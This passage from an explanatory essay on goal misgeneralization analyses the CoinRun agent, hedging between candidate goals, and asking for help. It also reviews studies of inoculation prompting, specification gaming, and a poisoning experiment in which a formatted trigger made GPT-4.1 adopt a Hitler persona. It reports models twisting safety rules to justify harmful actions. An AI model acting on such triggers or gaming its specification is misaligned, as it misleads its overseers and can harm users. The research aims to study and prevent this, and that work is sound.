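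Like the CoinRun levels, the ten examples fitted two rules equally well, in this case "ask about the unknowns" and "always ask at least one question first". But the text at the top stated which rule applied, and 6 is plainly not an unknown variable. One can therefore say Gopher got it wrong without appealing to an intention it never received, or to a reward function that someone extended to new cases.

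### The agent's own estimates of reward

It might also be possible to show that the CoinRun agent made an error by its own standard. The critic's estimates of future reward were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was in view. Langosco and colleagues calculated how much a small change in each pixel would change the estimate, and found it at least as sensitive to the wall at the end as to the coin.

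Unlike the act of running right, the critic's estimate of future reward can be false. The estimate is too high if the critic predicts a large reward at a wall with no coin and no reward comes. It is too low if the character is about to touch a coin halfway through a level and the estimate is no higher than it would be without the coin. We can identify both errors without attributing a goal to the agent. But the estimates are false only because the program rewards collecting coins. If it had rewarded reaching the end instead, both estimates would have been correct.

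A mismatch between the actor and the critic would be a different kind of error, because it could be established without asking what the program rewards. Langosco and colleagues tested for such a mismatch by letting the character pass through the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest around the 35th time step, when the character was just to the left of the wall. The character ran on into the region where the estimate was lower, as it did every time it reached the wall. Langosco and colleagues say that the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", and that a mismatch like this could lead an agent to the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

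The actor does not use the critic's estimates when it chooses a move, so it is misleading to compare the agent to a weak-willed person who judges one place to be the best and then walks away from it. During training, the algorithm uses those estimates to work out whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and adjusts the actor accordingly. After training, deleting the critic would not change any of the actor's moves. The estimates record what one part of the system learned, and it is doubtful whether they count as the agent's own judgment of where to go.

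The permeable wall was also new to both parts. "Go to the wall" and "keep moving right" required the same moves in every original level, so the disagreement comes from another pair of goals that training did not separate.

If the actor has any standard of its own, the best guess is getting as far right as possible, and it did very well by that standard. It can be criticized for not hedging between the coin and the end only if it can tell that there are two goals to choose from.

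## How an agent should act when the reward fits two goals

It is harsh to fault an agent for guessing the wrong goal when it had no way to learn from its training which one was right. A fairer test is how it would act if it noticed that it did not know. Such an agent would keep both goals in mind, and in many levels it could do fairly well whichever one was rewarded.

### Visiting both ends

Suppose the agent is in cell 3 of the same five-cell game, but the coin is now in cell 1 and the episode runs until the agent earns the reward, instead of stopping after four moves. The agent believes with probability p that touching the coin earns the reward, and with probability 1 − p that reaching cell 5 does. If it goes left, it touches the coin on its second move, when a reward is worth 0.9. If that earns no reward, it can reach cell 5 on its sixth move, when a reward is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

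| Plan | Value if the coin pays | Value if cell 5 pays | Average at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| coin only | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| cell 5 only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| coin, then cell 5 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.745 |
| cell 5, then coin | 0.59 | 0.9 | 0.745 |

For other values of p, going to the coin first is worth 0.9p + 0.59(1 − p), and going to cell 5 first is worth 0.59p + 0.9(1 − p). So the agent should start with the likelier goal and, unless it is completely certain of that goal, turn back if it gets no reward there. Turning back loses nothing here, because the episode would already be over if the first end had given the reward. Even an agent that is 99% sure of cell 5 gains a little by going back for the coin (0.897 against 0.891).

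The training levels contain no evidence about p, so any value the agent gives p reflects what it assumed beforehand. That assumption determines where the agent should go first, but it hardly affects whether the agent should turn back.

In real CoinRun, touching the coin also ends the level. If the coin ended the five-cell game too, an agent that went to the coin first would earn nothing when the reward was for reaching cell 5, so it should visit cell 5 first unless p was above about 0.74. An agent that ran past the coin to the wall and then came back for it could therefore have been acting sensibly, and the trained CoinRun agent is easier to criticise for staying at the wall than for going there.

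### When the level does not end

In the training levels that Langosco and colleagues used, every reward also ended the episode. An agent that reaches the wall and is still playing therefore has new evidence, even if it receives no reward signal. If the wall paid, and reward still ended the level, the level would be over. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin pays rises from p to

p × 1 / (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0) = 1.

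The weak point is the assumption that reward still ends the level. Reward and the end of the level also always occurred together in training, so the agent would be relying on one untested pairing to decide whether another one holds.

An agent without memory cannot use this evidence. In the five-cell game, such an agent chooses its move from its own position and the coin's. When it comes back from cell 5 to cell 4, it observes the same things as when it first passed through. If its move in each cell is fixed, it goes right again, so it can collect the reward at only one end. Moving at random helps slightly. Among policies that treat the two ends alike, the best one always turns back at an end and continues outward from cells 2 and 4 about 73% of the time. It earns about 0.53, well short of 0.745.

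Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this problem is general. After limited training, several versions of the game remain possible, and the agent does not know which one it is playing. Part of the game is therefore hidden from it, even if every image shows the whole level. They prove that the best policy for new levels generally needs memory, and that the best policy without memory may have to act at random.

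In one experiment, an agent had to name the item in a picture. It lost a point for each wrong guess and kept guessing until it was right. An agent trained with a standard algorithm repeated the same wrong guess indefinitely, much as the CoinRun agent keeps jumping against the wall. An agent that can remember its guesses should try the most likely label first, then the next most likely, and so on. An agent without memory should guess each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its belief in that label. For example, if it is 80% sure of one label and 20% sure of another, it should guess the first label two-thirds of the time. It will make 0.8 wrong guesses on average, compared with 0.2 for an agent with memory.

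An agent needs memory to do this, but memory alone is not enough. In the original levels, play ended when the agent reached the coin at the wall, so training would never have rewarded turning back, even in an agent that could remember where it had been.

### An agent with two candidate rewards

The agent built by Armstrong and colleagues comes closest to hedging in CoinRun itself. After exploring levels where the coin had been moved, it had two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end.

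A "prudent" version of the agent pursued the average of the two goals, which amounts to setting p at 0.5. In the five-cell game, half a reward at each end is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.59, which is again 0.745. In CoinRun, pursuing both goals raised the share of levels in which the agent got the coin by about six percentage points over the ordinary agent, and letting a person choose between the goals added about six more. Some of the first gain may have come from practice, since the new agent kept learning in levels with the coin moved and the ordinary agent did not. But the agent given the person's choice also went back for the coin in a level where the ordinary agent stayed stuck at the wall, as an agent whose goal was the coin would do.

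The paper does not explain how the proprietary algorithm narrowed all the rewards that fit the training levels to these two candidates, which is arguably the hardest part of the problem. The agent also depended on someone moving the coin in the levels it explored.

The person provided a single bit of information by choosing which of two pictures showed what people want. This took very little work, but it gave the agent information about the designer's intent that the rewards had not. Armstrong and colleagues expect that the agent will eventually be able to make this choice itself. To do so, it would need a reason beyond the rewards it has received to prefer one candidate goal, since both fit all of those rewards.

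### When to ask

An agent could also ask someone which goal is right. In the five-cell game with p = 0.5, an agent that knows the answer before it moves earns 0.9 instead of 0.745, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than 0.155. If the episode lasts only four moves, the agent cannot visit both ends, and knowing the answer adds 0.45. Once the agent has reached cell 5 and the game has continued, the answer adds nothing, because the agent can already work out that the coin gives the reward. Help is therefore most useful early, and when the agent cannot try both goals.

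The agents tested by Trinh and colleagues mostly asked the expert for help late, at the right-hand wall. One interpretation the researchers offer is that the agent asked there because the level had not ended with a reward as expected. Asking still helped somewhat, because the agent would otherwise have stayed at the wall, but the expert supplied only the next move, not the goal.

The method may also have measured the wrong kind of uncertainty. For example, an agent asked for help when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold based on its training levels. This detects uncertainty about which move to make. An agent that has learned only to run right can be certain of its next move when it passes a coin, even though a person watching would see two possible goals.

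Trinh and colleagues compared methods that asked equally often, rather than subtracting a penalty for asking from the reward, because the cost of a supervisor's time varies so much between applications. To see how much better the timing could be, they trained the two helper programs, which decided when the expert should take over, directly on levels with the coin moved. The resulting teams did better than the expert alone. A designer who could train on such levels would hardly need the helpers, but the result shows that there was a lot to gain from asking at the right moments.

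### Putting the task into words

Starace's 2023 master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, proposed describing the task to the agent in words. The policy receives a sentence, such as "go to the key", along with its observations. A sentence can specify whether the designer means the coin or the end of the level, which the reward cannot do if both always earn the same reward.

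However, the sentence has to vary during training. If every CoinRun level came with the words "collect the coin", the network could ignore them and still earn full reward. It would also have to train on other tasks, so that what it should do depended on the words.

Language models are better subjects for testing the idea because they already know a great deal about what sentences mean before this kind of training begins. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) created an ambiguity very like CoinRun's by training GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned by imitating examples, not from rewards, but the two features always occurred together, as the coin and the end of the level did. With no further instruction, the model learned both habits and carried them over to unrelated requests.

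Tan and colleagues then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for the test. The model answered in English, often in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The example answers were the same in both cases, so the instruction determined which habit the model kept.

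The instruction describes the habit that the designers do not want. Tan and colleagues suggest that this works because a model told to speak Spanish already does so, and training then does less to change its default language. The instruction does not mention capitals, so the model learns to use them. The equivalent in CoinRun, assuming the agent understood the words, would be to tell it during training to run to the end and then drop the instruction afterwards.

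In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, a second team working at the same time (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a spurious cue in the usual sense. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. The test data reversed this pattern. Models told during training to score ambience reviews higher did much better on the test than models trained without the instruction, and the best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost to the cue. Instructions about other things, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well.

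Similar methods work when the model learns from a reward. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a model writes answers under instructions that discourage some misbehaviour, such as flattery. It is then trained as if it had written them under more permissive instructions. The scoring rule stays the same, but the model learns less of the misbehaviour that the rule mistakenly rewards.

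The words in these experiments remove an unwanted habit, but in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) they supply a goal. The training examples expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, that fit a general liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all. Before training on these examples, one model trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another trained on documents that explained them by American values. Both then trained on the same cheese examples. Afterwards, the first tended to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second tended to endorse more pro-American political opinions. The documents had less effect on models that had not trained on the cheese examples, so both the documents and the examples contributed.

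### Instructions as another cue

Words don't fully settle the goal, because a learner has to interpret them using what it has already learned about them. Tan and colleagues showed this by first teaching a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. A similar lesson about Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect.

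Small changes in wording can also matter. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user's answer to a problem was always correct, which risked teaching it to agree with users who were wrong. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this tendency. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective, even though most readers would take the two sentences to mean the same thing.

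An instruction that appears in every training example is a constant feature of the training data, like the coin's position in CoinRun, so the model may learn to behave a certain way only when that instruction is present. The post *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* found that, in some of the seven experimental set-ups it examined, a fixed but irrelevant sentence also weakened the trained habits once it was removed. In a repeat of the test with two habits, writing in Spanish and writing in capitals, the instruction weakened both and not just the one it named. Rephrasing the instruction in many ways brought back the wanted habit, but also some of the unwanted one. Most of these results rest on one training run per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

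Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a behavior trained under one instruction can also be triggered by an instruction with the opposite meaning. They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 personal questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The 90 questions shared an unusual format, and when later asked for its name in that format, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training examples reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten runs when the test omitted the instruction. When the test included it, the rate was close to 100%. The model also often answered "Hitler" when given the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

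The model seems to have treated the wording of the instruction at least partly as a cue, since a model that went purely by the meaning would not respond this way. The results varied widely between training runs, and with a different training instruction the persona returned only when the test used very similar wording.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a remedy that resembles moving the coin in some levels. Training examples that show the unwanted habit keep a fixed instruction, while clean examples come with a mixture of neutral prompts, unrelated statements and negations of the instruction. Similar wording then accompanies different behaviour during training, which narrows the range of prompts that trigger the habit.

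Explaining the reasons for an instruction may also help. When Li and colleagues trained models on documents that contained only safety rules, the models sometimes reinterpreted the rules to justify harmful actions. One model did this in 20% of cases, compared with 12% when the documents included more detailed rules and 2% when they also explained the values behind the rules. So words can make one reading of the training data much more likely than another, but they are further evidence that the learner has to interpret, and people still have to decide which words to use.

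### Missing goals and conflicting goals

Hedging works only if the agent considers the right goal possible. Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the true game is among those the agent considers, with suitable probabilities. Their practical method trains four policies on different random selections of the training levels and penalises disagreement between them. They tried it on four games from the same collection as CoinRun, and it did better than a standard method in three. But in the original CoinRun, the coin is at the end of every training level, so all four policies could learn to run right, and their agreement would not show that the coin might be the goal.

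Listing every possible goal does not solve the problem, because the agent would have to visit the monsters, the crates and every ledge in case one of them gave a reward. Each visit would delay the others, and some would kill the character. Someone has to decide which goals are worth considering, or the agent needs a bias that favours sensible ones.

Sometimes an agent cannot pursue both goals on the list. In the maze with a yellow gem and a red line, an agent that may touch only one object has to choose. A model trained on the cheese preferences might have to recommend either an expensive American car or a cheap foreign one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave it to future work to find training methods that treat the goal as uncertain in rare levels and still lead to safe behaviour. If the agent can neither try both goals nor ask, the best it can do is pursue the more likely one. Its choice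 then depends entirely on p, and the training levels contain no evidence about p.
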